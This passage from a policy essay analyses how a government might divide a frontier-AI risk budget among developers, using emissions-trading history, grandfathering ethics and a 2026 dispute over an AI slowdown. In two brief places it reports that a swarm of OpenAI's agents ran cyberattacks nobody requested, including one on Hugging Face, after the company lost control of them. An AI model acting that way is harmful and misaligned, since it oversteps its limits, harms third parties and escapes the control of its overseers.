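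A regulator could deal with this by reviewing every sale and adjusting the number of units the buyer receives. But companies would have to pay for the review without knowing whether the regulator would approve the trade. Fowlie and Perloff describe a theoretical model by Montero in which such costs and uncertainty together make companies with more permits more likely to emit more. The review would therefore bring back some of the dependence on starting shares that trading should remove.

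A government might prefer to ban trading altogether. It could have security reasons for controlling who develops the most capable models, or it might find a market in the chance of human extinction politically impossible to defend. The starting shares would then determine how much risk each developer may impose, and how much it costs to stay within the budget. With the costs assumed above, in millions of dollars:

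| Starting shares | A, B, C, D | Total cost with ideal trading | Total cost without trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| By past risk | 75, 15, 10, 0 | 715 | 1,134 |
| By past compute | 50, 30, 20, 0 | 715 | 995 |
| Equal | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 715 | 823 |

Grandfathering does worst here largely because D has no units and could have made good use of 20. (Under equal shares, C would leave 5 units unused.) Equal shares could do worse than grandfathering if the costs were different, for instance if A could not reduce its risk cheaply. But without trading, a developer with no starting share cannot legally do any work to which the assessors attribute risk, however good its models or precautions would be.

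### Exchanges, resale duties and holding limits

A defender of grandfathering could reply that a government can make the market work by requiring all sales to go through a public exchange where sellers do not know who is buying. Assessors would approve buyers beforehand, so nobody would have to pay for a separate review of each sale. These rules would reduce trading costs and prevent A from selling to B while refusing D. But A could still offer too few units, and with only four developers, it might easily guess who was bidding.

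The government could go further and require A to offer some or all of its free units for sale every year. A would keep the proceeds, so it would still receive the value of those units. But if A could also bid, it could outbid everyone else for its own units, because it would be paying itself. This requirement would therefore need a rule against buying back, or a limit on how many units one developer may hold.

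If the limit were 50 units, A would have to sell 25 of its 75 units instead of the 19 it would otherwise sell. The price would fall from $19.8 million to $16.5 million, and D would use 15 units instead of 12. A limit of 40 would produce the least-cost result, but we know the right number only because the example includes it. A regulator that set the limit at 30 would force A to make cuts that others could have made more cheaply.

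Fixing the price instead would require the same kind of guess. If A had to sell to anyone who offered $5 million a unit, the other three would ask to buy about 46 units, and A's last cuts would cost it more than $10 million a unit.

For emissions markets, Hintermann recommends getting companies trading quickly and warns against giving the largest ones most of their allowances for free. More participation would help less in AI, because there would still be few frontier developers even if all of them traded every day. A smaller free share for A would help more. If A started with 50 units instead of 75 and could still move the price, it would use about 45 units instead of 56, much closer to the least-cost level of 40.

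## New entrants, closures and the position of incumbents

Any rule based on past activity gives incumbents something that newcomers have to buy. That makes incumbents richer, but it doesn't necessarily entrench them. A company is entrenched when it keeps an advantage because of the rule rather than because it outperforms its rivals, as when a power company leads because the law keeps better plants out. Whether a better newcomer can still replace an incumbent depends on how the rule treats companies that start and companies that stop.

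### Entry and exit in the two programs

Most later American power plants received no free allowances, and the incumbents who held them might refuse to sell. Congress therefore had EPA hold back 2.8% of each year's allowances. EPA auctioned most of these and passed the proceeds to the utilities that would otherwise have received them. It offered the rest at a fixed price of $1,500 each, mainly to reassure independent power producers. Allowances traded for well under $300 through the 1990s, so few buyers needed the fixed-price offer.

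When an American plant retired, its owner went on receiving its allowances, as Bialek, Gregory and colleagues note in *Still your grandfather's boiler* (2022).

European governments set aside part of each national cap for new plants and gave them those allowances for free. When a plant closed, they usually stopped its allocation. No government wanted to lose a new power station to a neighbor that offered free allowances, or to keep rewarding a company that had closed a factory and moved the jobs abroad.

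The American rules distort decisions less, although they look harsher on newcomers. Suppose an old plant and a new one each emit 5,000 tons a year, and an allowance costs $150. The new plant's owner pays $750,000 a year for allowances, and the old plant's owner forgoes the same amount by using allowances it could have sold. If the new plant's other costs are $1 million a year lower, its total cost is also $1 million lower, whoever received the free allowances. The incumbent would receive the same allowances after closing the old plant, so they give it no reason to keep the plant open.

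This reasoning assumes that the newcomer can raise the money and find a seller. Both were realistic for a new power plant in a market with hundreds of other plants.

### Why old plants stayed open

If a plant loses its free allowances when it closes, its owner has to count that loss when deciding whether to close it. Suppose an old European coal plant emits a million tonnes a year and receives 900,000 free allowances, worth €20 each. Its electricity brings in €12 million a year more than it costs to produce, not counting allowances. If the plant runs, the owner has to buy 100,000 allowances for €2 million and keeps €10 million.

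| Rule on closure | Owner's yearly gain if the plant runs | Owner's yearly gain if it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Owner keeps the allowances | €10 million | €18 million |
| Government withdraws them | €10 million | €0 |

An owner that can keep the allowances after closing the plant will close it and sell them, but one that would lose them will keep running a plant that uses €20 million of allowances to earn €12 million. It might also run the plant just enough each year to count as open. If the cap is tight, total emissions don't rise, but another company has to cut a million tonnes at a higher cost.

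Zoettl, an economist at the University of Munich, argues that basing free allowances on installed plants distorts companies' investment decisions. The distortion affects new plants as well as old ones, because a company can earn allowances by building one.

### New coal plants in Germany

Germany gave new power plants free allowances at rates that depended on their fuel, roughly 0.75 tonnes per megawatt-hour for coal and 0.365 for gas. At those rates, an 800-megawatt coal plant running 7,500 hours a year would receive 4.5 million allowances, worth €90 million at €20 each. A gas plant that produced the same amount of electricity would receive 2.2 million, worth €44 million.

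Each plant would get about as many allowances as it needed, so the cap would not put coal at a disadvantage when a company chose what to build. If Germany had used the gas rate for both plants, the coal plant's owner would have had to spend €46 million a year on 2.3 million allowances.

Pahle, Fan and Schill (2011), in *How Emission Certificate Allocations Distort Fossil Investments*, used a numerical model of Germany's power sector and found that the country's allocation rules for new plants had substantially strengthened the incentive to build hard-coal plants instead of gas ones. Expected windfall profits covered more than half the capital cost of a hard-coal plant. Auctioning all the allowances, or allocating them at a single rate for every fuel, would have made gas the main choice. Merely shortening the period of free allocation would not have been enough, because coal had other economic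 advantages.

The model measures incentives and does not show why any particular company built a coal plant. Pahle and colleagues acknowledge that Germany's "dash for coal" had several possible causes. Still, the result suggests that giving newcomers free allowances is not enough to make a system fair, because Germany gave more to the dirtier newcomers.

### Old boilers under the Clean Air Act

The best evidence on how long an incumbent's advantage can last comes from an older American rule without a cap. In 1977 Congress created New Source Review, a permitting process for new and substantially modified plants. It required large new coal boilers to meet an emission-rate limit and to remove up to 90% of the sulfur dioxide their coal would otherwise have released.

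In practice, that meant installing a scrubber, which cleans the exhaust gas. A scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million, plus up to $2 million a year to run. Existing boilers were exempt unless their owners modified them in ways that increased emissions.

Lawmakers expected the old boilers to retire after about 30 years of service, but more than 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still operating in 2018. By the late 1980s, some of Duke Energy's exempt plants had deteriorated so badly that they were often or always out of service. Rather than scrap them, the company replaced or redesigned boiler parts, at several times the original cost of the whole generating unit.

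To estimate the exemption's effect, Bialek and colleagues collected data on 1,238 coal boilers at 429 power plants between 1985 and 2017, when 542 of the boilers retired. They compared exempt boilers with regulated ones, adjusting for age, size, state sulfur rules, the price of sulfur allowances and other differences. They classified each boiler by its original status because owners who gave up the exemption to make an upgrade were probably not typical.

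On average, an exempt boiler ran 787 more hours a year. It emitted 2.05 pounds more sulfur dioxide per megawatt of capacity for each hour it ran, and it was 1.5 percentage points less likely to retire in any given year. If the yearly chance of retirement fell from 2% to 0.5%, for example, a boiler's chance of lasting another 20 years would rise from 67% to 90%.

Bialek and colleagues calculated that about 500 exempt boilers would have emitted around 1.5 million tons less in 1998, roughly a third of their emissions, if they had faced the same rules as new boilers. They estimated the damage from those extra emissions at $65 billion that year, falling to a little over $10 billion by 2017.

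The dollar figures are rough. They value every ton at the damage done by one additional ton, which probably overstates the total. But they assume that coal plants would have generated just as much electricity without the exemption, which understates it.

A more serious difficulty is that exempt boilers were older and smaller than regulated ones. In the raw data they ran less and retired more often, so the results depend on the statistical adjustments. When Bialek and colleagues compared only the more similar boilers that entered service between 1972 and 1994, the effects were smaller but in the same direction. The exemption also mattered less where states had their own strict sulfur rules, and its effect on running hours was no longer significant after 2010.

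### Exemptions compared with free allowances

People call both the boiler exemption and the sulfur allowances grandfathering, but the two gave owners different incentives. An exempt boiler could emit another ton at no cost, nothing limited total emissions, and the exemption had value only while the boiler ran. Under the Acid Rain Program, the owner of the same boiler gave up an allowance for every ton emitted, a cap fixed total emissions, and the owner kept receiving allowances after the boiler retired. Bialek and colleagues think free sulfur allowances probably had no effect on how much boilers ran or when they retired.

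The old-boiler study is therefore evidence against exempting incumbents from a standard, and it has little bearing on the American allowances. It is more relevant to the European ones because, although a European plant had to surrender an allowance for every tonne it emitted, it lost its free allowances when it closed, just as an old boiler lost its exemption.

A government could make the same choice for AI, although nobody has tested either approach there. It might require safety tests for new models and exempt those already in use, which would give companies a reason to keep old models in service. The effect would probably fade faster than it did for boilers, since developers replace their models far more often. If the exemption applied to companies instead of models, it could last as long as the companies.

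The closure problem would carry over to risk shares. Suppose developer C holds 10 units of risk, which would sell for $11 million each a year, and uses all of them on a project that earns $50 million a year. If C could keep its share after leaving frontier development, it would drop the project and sell the units for $110 million a year. If the government withdrew the share when C left, C would continue with the project, and a developer with a better use for the units could not get them.

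Letting C keep its share is the more efficient rule, but a government would have trouble defending it. C would collect $110 million a year for a right to endanger people, even though it no longer used that right. The government could instead phase out the share over a few years after C left. C would then still have some reason to leave, and the units would eventually become available to others.

### The 2026 argument over slowing AI

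The public argument about incumbents in AI has so far concerned a slowdown, not risk shares. It began in September 2026 with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Dario Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading developer.

Amodei's two reasons were that AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its successors, and that over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, including one on the AI company Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it for safety research.

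The essay proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult and need government support.

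Critics quickly objected that the plan would protect the leading companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026).

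In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a Tech Policy Press article, Karpf (2026) argued that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei wanted the government to require other companies to adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already had. Karpf believed Amodei was sincere but thought it was a mistake to let the industry design its own regulation. Bank supervisors, the model for the embedded evaluators, work inside banks because the government requires it.

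In the Washington Monthly, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, were blunter and called the request for an exemption "a ruse". AI companies had by then approached both Congress and federal regulators about one. The Trump administration's reply supplied the title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. (In business slang, a moat is anything that protects a company from competitors.)

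One reply is that leading companies would lose their lead by slowing down alone, since everyone else would catch up, so doing so would be a poor way to protect their position. Amodei implies this by presenting coordination as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But this defense also worries critics, because companies that slow down together may lose nothing, and the burden of the delay could fall on customers.

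### Antitrust law

The argument reached the courts within about ten days. According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), the plaintiffs claimed that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers.

The main American antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. When competitors agree to restrict output, courts normally condemn the agreement without asking whether it did any good. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

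*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies this law to four ways in which developers might pause after a model fails a safety test. A company that paused on its own would face little legal risk. A contract between companies to pause would be legally dangerous, because a court could treat it as an agreement to restrict output. If each company instead signed up with the same outside auditor and promised to pause whenever any of them failed, the result might still look like a coordinated restriction, but a court would be more likely to apply the rule of reason. A pause required by law would not violate antitrust law.

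Most of the antitrust specialists whose November responses appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special antitrust exemption, but many wanted the agencies to publish guidance or answer companies' questions in advance. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another, citing a Supreme Court decision about professional engineers, doubted that agencies or courts could legally weigh safety benefits against harm to competition.

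According to Felstead, companies that obeyed a government risk budget would be safe from prosecution. They would be much more exposed if they privately agreed on how much risk each could use, because that would in effect be an agreement on how much each could produce. But antitrust law determines only who may set the limit, so a lawful limit could still entrench incumbents.

### Limits on leaders and shares for leaders

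A limit on the leading companies is grandfathering only if it reserves them a share because of their past, regardless of whether they asked for it. Suppose the leader uses 100 units of compute for research and a smaller rival uses 60, growing by 50% a year. If the government limits every company to 100 units, the leader has to stop growing and the rival catches up in the second year. If it instead grandfathers each company at its current use, the rival stays at 60 for as long as the rule lasts, however good its work is, and a new company gets nothing.

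By this test, the AI Futures Project's ceiling is not grandfathering, because it is the same for every company. A percentage cap on research compute comes closer, since it allows the largest company the most research. Amodei's "limits on the rate" of progress could amount to grandfathering or not, depending on their design. A ceiling on how capable any model may be in a given year would let rivals catch up. A rule that let each company improve its own models by the same amount each year would preserve the existing order, because every company would start from its current position.

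The critics' complaint is therefore strongest where a slowdown would also bind companies that are behind, or impose costs on them that only a large company can easily bear. If a team of evaluators cost $5 million a year, the expense would be negligible next to Anthropic's $40 billion a year of compute spending, but it would take a tenth of a smaller company's $50 million budget. Such costs can entrench incumbents even without grandfathering, and a government can avoid much of the problem by exempting small developers whose models are well short of the frontier.

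### A safer newcomer

In the four-developer example, D gets nothing under any rule based on past activity. How much that matters depends on what D would have done.

Suppose D is the safest of the four and creates half a unit of risk for each unit of compute, while B and C each create one unit and A creates three. The table shows how much frontier compute the four could use within the risk budget of 100 units if none of them traded or changed its precautions. In two rows, the government takes a fifth of each incumbent's share and gives it to D.

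| Rule | Shares of A, B, C, D | Total compute |
|---|---|---|
| Past risk | 75, 15, 10, 0 | 50 |
| Past risk, with a fifth for D | 60, 12, 8, 20 | 80 |
| Past compute | 50, 30, 20, 0 | 67 |
| Past compute, with a fifth for D | 40, 24, 16, 20 | 93 |

Leaving D out reduces compute by 26 to 30 units, which is more than B or C uses under either rule once the cap applies, except for B's 30 under the past-compute rule. The government could also use the benefit of including D to lower risk. Under the past-risk rule with a fifth for D, it could allow the original 50 units of compute and cut the risk budget from 100 units to about 63.

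This is entrenchment in the strict sense, because A keeps the largest share even though it is the most dangerous, and D never gets the chance to prove that it is safer.

If trading were allowed, D could buy 20 units at $11 million each, but it would need a rival willing to sell and $220 million a year in cash, possibly before it had a product.

The obvious remedy is a reserve for newcomers, but it would have to be much larger than the American one, which was 2.8% of allowances. The same share of a 100-unit budget would be about a seventh of what D uses here. EPA needed only a small reserve because newcomers could also buy from many utilities, few of which would have been their direct competitors. Any auction of the reserve would also have to exclude incumbents, because otherwise A could buy all of it to keep D out.

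The government could also give the reserve away, but Germany's experience suggests that it should not base each newcomer's share on the risk that company expects to create. Suppose D and another new company, E, each plan to use 40 units of compute, and E creates two units of risk per unit of compute. If allowances covered expected risk, D would get 20 and E would get 80. If every company got half an allowance per unit of compute, each would get 20, and E would have to become safer or use less compute.

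The assessors might be wrong about D, because a newcomer has no record and has an incentive to promise that it will be careful. A regulator could give D a few units at first and release more as evidence came in. This would delay D but let it earn a share by its performance, which would be impossible under a baseline from before it existed.

### Shares between countries

The same problem would arise if governments divided a global risk budget between countries. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Dividing 100 units between the two countries by current compute would give the United States 90 and China 10, while dividing them by population would give China about 80. Parrack proposes neither division, but uses the ratio to argue that the United States has room to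 slow down because its compute matters more than its lead of a few months in research. China would probably object that American restrictions on chip exports had helped to create the ratio, so a share based on compute would penalize it twice. A fixed baseline would also preserve the nine-to-one division however many chips China later made, while an updated one would give both countries another reason to build more.

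## Whether past emissions or past AI development create a moral claim

If the United States claimed 90 of 100 units of risk because it already had most of the computing power, it would have to explain why having had more in the past entitles it to more in the future. Philosophers have looked for such an explanation in the case of greenhouse gases, but E-International Relations' *Legitimate Expectations about Stranded Fossil Fuel Reserves* reports that the field has overwhelmingly rejected the defenses of grandfathering offered so far.

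Even supporters of grandfathering often defend it only as necessary to get large emitters to accept a limit. Bovens (2011), in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, compares such a deal to a concession to the Mafia, which may prevent a bloodbath but isn't fair. Bovens asks whether large emitters also have a moral claim.

### Homesteading the atmosphere

Bovens begins with John Locke's seventeenth-century account of how people can come to own unowned land. Some people fence off parts of an unused common and farm them. They may take no more than they can put to good use, and they must leave "enough and as good" for others, which Bovens interprets as making nobody worse off. Once new farms would harm other people, the community stops anyone from taking more land. Some people end up with large farms, some with small ones, and some with none because they preferred to work for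 wages. Bovens sees nothing unfair in this inequality.

He then applies the same reasoning to the atmosphere, which can absorb a certain amount of greenhouse gas without harm. The first steam engine in England made nobody worse off in Tuvalu, the Pacific island state that rising seas now threaten. Early industry made productive use of an unused resource and left enough for others, so on this view it acquired a claim to keep using it.

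Nobody can fence off a piece of the atmosphere, but Bovens points out that fish are also hard to fence off. If a lake becomes overfished, a community can still give each fisher a quota that reflects past investment in boats.

A harder problem is that the world discovered the limit on emissions only after passing it. Bovens imagines fruit growers who learn that their orchards are draining a shared water source. They would all have to cut back, but he thinks their neighbors would still give some weight to what they had planted while there was enough water. On this view, countries have a claim only to what they were emitting before emissions became harmful. Bovens considers any emissions above that level illicit, even if nobody knew about the harm at the time, and thinks rich countries owe poorer ones financial help because of them.

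Bovens also denies that the original claims last forever. He writes that telling India and the United States to keep their emissions per person at a ratio of 1 to 100 would border on "moral madness". He compares emission rights to boat licenses on a crowded lake. Someone who can't get a license can find another hobby or another lake, but a country that can't industrialize stays poor.

The philosopher Robert Nozick discussed a similar case, in which every well in a desert runs dry except one. He thought the owner might be allowed to charge a monopoly price if the well had survived through good management, but not if it had survived by luck. Bovens concludes that owners can lose their rights when other people suffer badly and the owners can't attribute what they have to their own stewardship. He adds that the claim from stewardship weakens as heirs take over. He defends unequal emission rights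 that gradually become more equal.

Knight (2012), in *What is grandfathering?*, objects that even this starting point is wrong. People seem to have an equal right to claim unowned things only while some are left, and later generations arrive after everything has been claimed. Kamminga (2020), in *The Intrinsic Justifiability of Grandfathering in Climate Politics*, also criticizes Bovens for relying on "first-come first-served", but he defends rich countries' claims on other grounds, arguing that coal and oil became resources only because some societies worked out how to use them.

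Bovens's argument is most convincing where the early use was harmless and latecomers can easily do without the resource, conditions that fit the boats much better than carbon.

### The cost of changing course

Knight thinks producing carbon dioxide cannot earn anyone a right to produce more. He defends a more moderate kind of grandfathering, in which past emissions are one reason for a larger share and other reasons can outweigh it. Past emissions matter because of people's welfare, since someone whose job, home and habits depend on high emissions loses more by cutting to a given low level than someone who is almost there already.

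*Moderate Emissions Grandfathering* (Knight 2013) gives an example in which two equally rich people emit 10 and 5 tonnes and must cut their total to 10. Equal shares would make the first person cut 5 tonnes and the second none. Knight would give them 6 and 4 tonnes, so the first cuts 4 and the second cuts 1. If a poor person also needed emissions, Knight would meet that need first.

Knight applies this to Australia and Germany, which had similar incomes in 2009 but emitted 18.2 and 9 tonnes per person. A limit of 6 tonnes per person for both would require Australia to cut emissions by 67% and Germany by 33%. If the limit were 8 tonnes for Australia and 4 for Germany, both would have to cut by about 56%.

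The philosopher Axel Gosseries objects that people can't claim compensation for losing an advantage they should have recognized as obviously illegitimate. When an employer stops discriminating against women, for instance, the men can't ask the women to compensate them for lost promotions. Knight agrees, but says the men who lose most might still have a claim on the men who lose least. He also doubts that most people in rich countries can see the harm in their emissions as plainly as a slave owner could see the harm in slavery. Nor does he hold them responsible for their governments' policies.

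Meyer and Sanklecha base a similar argument on people's expectations. In *How legitimate expectations matter in climate justice* (2014), they argue that people in industrialized countries have planned their lives around high emissions and would suffer significant harm if they had to give up those plans. But in an earlier paper, *Individual Expectations and Climate Justice* (2011), they found it morally permissible to expect such high emissions only "with major qualifications", because those emissions are far above a just level.

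*Legitimate Expectations* (Meyer and Truccone-Borgogno, 2022) argues that disappointed expectations may justify an exception when they undermine people's ability to plan, violate their basic rights or cause them extreme losses. People should also receive warning early enough to change their plans. All of these arguments are strongest for people with few alternatives, and during the time they need to adapt.

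### Why polluters might deserve less

Simon Caney, whom Kamminga quotes, thinks grandfathering gets the moral significance of the past backwards. He objects that it would keep poor countries poor by giving them few emission rights and would reward people for the behavior that caused the problem.

Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, argues that polluters should normally pay for the harm they cause. Many early emitters could not have known they were causing harm. Caney would still charge them, but no more than they gained from the activity. A factory owner who unknowingly did $10 million of damage and gained $2 million would owe $2 million. Caney thinks ignorance has not been an excuse for emitters since the 1990s.

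Caney admits that this principle can't cover everything, since many polluters are dead and some living ones are too poor to pay. He would have the wealthy cover the rest, with those whose wealth came from pollution paying more. If two people are equally rich but only one owes her wealth to high emissions, both can object that a charge would discourage enterprise or restrict their freedom. But only the one whose wealth didn't come from high emissions can add that she came by it justly.

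The case against past polluters is therefore strongest when they are alive, rich and knew what they were doing.

### Risk imposed without consent

Bovens, Knight and Caney were writing about greenhouse gases, so any application to AI risk is inference.

Bovens's homesteaders don't need anyone's permission to take land because nobody loses when they do. His argument works for early emissions because the atmosphere can absorb some gas harmlessly. But no risk of death is harmless in this way. If eight billion people face a 1% chance of extinction, the expected loss is 80 million lives. Halving the risk reduces the expected loss to 40 million, but any risk above zero leaves some expected loss.

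A defender of the developers could reply that people impose small risks on each other all the time. Drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission to drive, and almost everyone is better off in a world with cars. Developing early AI models may have been acceptable for the same reason, since they were useful and probably created hardly any risk of catastrophe.

But that reply supports only a small claim. Suppose developer A imposed 1 unit of risk a year before its work became seriously dangerous, and 150 units a year by the baseline period. On Bovens's reasoning, the earlier period gives A a claim to 1 unit at most. For carbon, he supposed that today's inequalities between countries were already roughly in place before emissions became harmful. Most of the growth of frontier AI developers has been much more recent.

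A defender could also point out that once the government has set a budget of 100 units, the public faces the same danger whoever holds them. If the assessments are right, that is true, and the lack of consent is an objection to the size of the budget rather than to how the government divides it. But the lack of consent still weakens A's position, because if A never had a right to endanger people, its permission comes entirely from the government, which can sell it or attach conditions. The government can at least claim to act for its own citizens, but foreigners would face the same risk without a vote.

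### What is left for latecomers

An essay in the Mary Robinson Foundation's *The Many Faces of Climate Justice* (2015) calls carbon emissions "zero-sum" because each unit one party emits is unavailable to others. An AI risk budget would work the same way. If A, B and C hold 75, 15 and 10 units of a 100-unit budget, nothing is left for D, so their holdings fail Locke's condition that "enough and as good" be left for others.

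This doesn't automatically cancel the incumbents' claims. In Bovens's story, the community closes the common at the point when latecomers can no longer take anything without doing harm. After that, the strength of the incumbents' claims depends on how badly the latecomers suffer. The founders of D are more like people who can't get a boat license, since they can put their money and talent into something else. A country with no share in frontier AI might lose far more, depending on how much economic and military power the technology brings. The argument for grandfathering is therefore weaker between countries than between companies.

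Locke's ban on waste is a bigger problem for A. In the baseline period, A created three units of risk for each unit of compute, while B and C created one. If A had worked as safely as they did, its 50 units of compute would have created 50 units of risk instead of 150. On this reading, A wasted the other 100 units and has no claim to them, unless they were an unavoidable result of having more capable models.

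Without the waste, the incumbents' claims would be 50, 30 and 20, the same as under the rule based on past compute. Under its own conditions, Bovens's argument therefore does not support shares based on past risk. If the standard were D's rate of half a unit of risk per unit of compute, the incumbents' claims would fall to 25, 15 and 10, and half of the budget would be unclaimed.

### What developers knew

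In 2023 many leading AI scientists and executives, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Anthropic spent about 1% as much on compute that year as its yearly rate by the third quarter of 2026. So it made nearly all of its investment after Amodei had called attention to the danger.

In 2023 a developer could have known that its work was dangerous and still reasonably predicted that no government would soon cap its risk. The law also allowed it to carry on. Writing about carbon, Meyer and Sanklecha separate the question of whether people have good grounds for an expectation from the question of whether that expectation is morally permissible. Correctly predicting that no cap was coming doesn't give a developer a right to what it gained in the meantime, any more than correctly predicting that the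 police won't intervene would.

Knight's excuse for ordinary emitters doesn't fit the developers well either. A commuter may never think about the victims of climate change, but Amodei has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10–25%, according to the Lawfare article *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025).

Even a company with a legitimate expectation would have a stronger claim to money it had lost than to future profits. If the cap made a data center useless, the government might owe its owner part of the construction cost. But the owner could probably use the data center for something else, and a permanent free share could be worth far more than the loss. At the trading example's price of $11 million a unit, A's 75 units would be worth $825 million a year.

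Polluter-pays reasoning fits AI developers better than countries in one respect, because the companies that created the risk still exist and their leaders knew about it. It fits them worse in another, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere, whereas a year of AI risk that ends without a catastrophe does not reduce the next year's risk budget. This makes it harder to argue that the incumbents have already used their share.

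AI developers' past work adds to the present danger because it produced today's models and drew in competitors. A regulator could therefore give these developers smaller shares of the permitted risk, but it would find it very hard to work out how much each company had contributed to the danger.

### Customers and employees

Knight treats individuals, not countries, as what ultimately matters morally. Companies should be treated the same way as countries, because a company can't suffer when it loses a permit, though its customers, employees and investors might.

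Suppose a hospital has built its record-keeping around one of A's models. If the cap applied only to developing new models, the hospital could keep using the old one and would lose only future improvements. If the cap also covered use, the hospital might lose a service it depended on, a kind of loss that Meyer and Truccone-Borgogno think could justify an exception.

The hospital has a claim to a working service and enough time to switch. It would be just as well off if B provided the service. Giving A free shares might not help the hospital, because European power companies received most of their allowances free and still charged customers for them. The government could instead give notice well in advance and reserve some risk units for essential services, whichever company ran them.

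Employees' claims are also separate from their employer's. A's engineers could work for D if D had a share, and the government could support anyone who lost a job. Investors have the weakest claim of the three, because they accepted the risk of losing money in return for the chance of large profits.

Part of Knight's argument still holds. If each developer received 25 units, A would have to cut its risk by 83%, B by 17% and C not at all. If such a sudden cut at A would seriously disrupt many people's lives, the government would have a reason to start A above 25 units and lower its share over a few years. Frontier AI changes so quickly that the adjustment should take much less time than rebuilding a country's power stations.

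### The same measure as a bill

Friedman would use a developer's size to calculate what it owes. He worries that no AI company could pay for the damage from a large enough disaster. The COVID-19 pandemic, for comparison, cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has too little financial reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

Under Friedman's proposal, which he calls shared residual liability, the other frontier companies would have to pay whatever the company responsible could not. Each would contribute in proportion to its riskiness, estimated from factors such as its compute, model size and AI revenue. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation already charges American banks according to formulas based on financial and risk measures. Friedman hopes companies would watch each other more closely if they might have to pay for each other's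 failures.

Suppose C causes a disaster that costs $450 billion, but C can pay only $50 billion. If compute were the only measure, A and B would split the other $400 billion in the ratio of 50 to 30, with A owing $250 billion and B $150 billion. D, with no compute yet, would owe nothing. The past-compute rule would give A half of the risk budget for the same 50 units of compute.

The two schemes are compatible, because Friedman uses compute as a sign of how dangerous a company is, while grandfathering uses it as a sign of how much the company has invested. But a company's large past compute does not by itself justify giving it permission to impose risk, since it could equally justify charging it. The permission needs a further argument, such as Bovens's or Knight's.

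A government could use the same compute figure to set both a company's share of catastrophic risk and its liability. A company that exaggerated its compute to get a larger share would then also increase what it might have to pay. This would be an imperfect deterrent, since nobody could collect payment after human extinction. It would also weaken if shares depended on a fixed baseline while liability depended on current compute.

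### Competence at safety

Incumbents could also argue that they should have larger shares because they are better at safety. They employ many of the specialists and have the most experience with the most capable models. Friedman considers a related exception to his own rule. He would normally make the company that caused a disaster pay until it had nothing left, but he suggests that it might sometimes be better to save the company, for example if it were close to a major safety breakthrough. If it failed, its staff and technology might go to less scrupulous companies.

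Friedman's exception depends on what a particular company can contribute in the future, and past size is poor evidence of that. In the four-developer example, A is both the largest company and the most dangerous. OpenAI lost control of the agents that attacked Hugging Face even though it was a leader.

A safer company also needs fewer units of risk to do the same work. At their baseline rates, 20 units of risk would allow A less than 7 units of compute, B 20, and D 40, so equal shares of risk would already favor the most competent developer. If the government wanted to encourage safety further, it could give extra units of risk to companies that had reduced their risk per unit of compute and take them back if that rate rose again.

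A share based on a fixed baseline can't adjust in this way. Company A would keep its units even if its best safety researchers left for company D. If incumbents are more competent, they can earn the extra units by passing the same tests as everyone else. Safety research that creates little risk would need hardly any units, so a company could continue it with a very small share.

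## Free allowances as the price of consent, and their withdrawal

Even if incumbents have no moral claim to free allowances, a government may have to offer them something to get a cap passed. For most of the 1980s, opponents in Congress blocked every bill to control acid rain. The bill that finally passed gave utilities free allowances expected to be worth about $5 billion a year. Defenders of grandfathering infer that these allowances secured the cap's passage. They probably did help to assemble a majority, but the most generous allocations did not go to the bill's main opponents.

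### Who gained from the 1990 allocation

The most detailed study of the bargain comes from two economists who were close to it. Joskow and Schmalensee, in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* (1998), compared each state's actual Phase II allowances with what it would have received under simpler rules that issued the same total. (Schmalensee had helped to prepare the administration's proposal, and Joskow later advised EPA on the regulations.)

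One of these rules cut every unit's past emissions by the same percentage, which is pure grandfathering. A "simple rule" multiplied each unit's past fuel use by its own emission rate or 1.2 pounds, whichever was lower. A "base case" added the final law's general provisions for different fuels and ages of plant. The last rule minimized total costs, assuming that states could not trade with each other.

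Congress never voted on the allocation separately, so Joskow and Schmalensee simulated the votes. They assumed that members would support whichever rule gave their own state more allowances. They also ran versions that left out states where the difference was below 5%, because the real provisions were so complicated that members could easily have misjudged a small gain or loss.

| Proposed change | States counted | Senate | House |
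|---|---|---|---|
| From equal percentage cuts to the simple rule | All | 70–24 | 303–126 |
| From the simple rule to the actual allocation | All | 50–44 | 209–220 |
| From the simple rule to the actual allocation | Differences of 5% or more | 40–24 | 170–113 |
| From the base case to the actual allocation | All | 42–52 | 207–222 |
| From the base case to the actual allocation | Differences of 5% or more | 28–28 | 138–106 |

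Pure grandfathering would have lost by almost three to one in the Senate, because it favored a few states with very dirty plants at the expense of everyone else. The actual allocation did reasonably well against alternatives, but only if members ignored small differences. Any allocation could have lost to some alternative, since a majority can always gain by taking a little from the minority.

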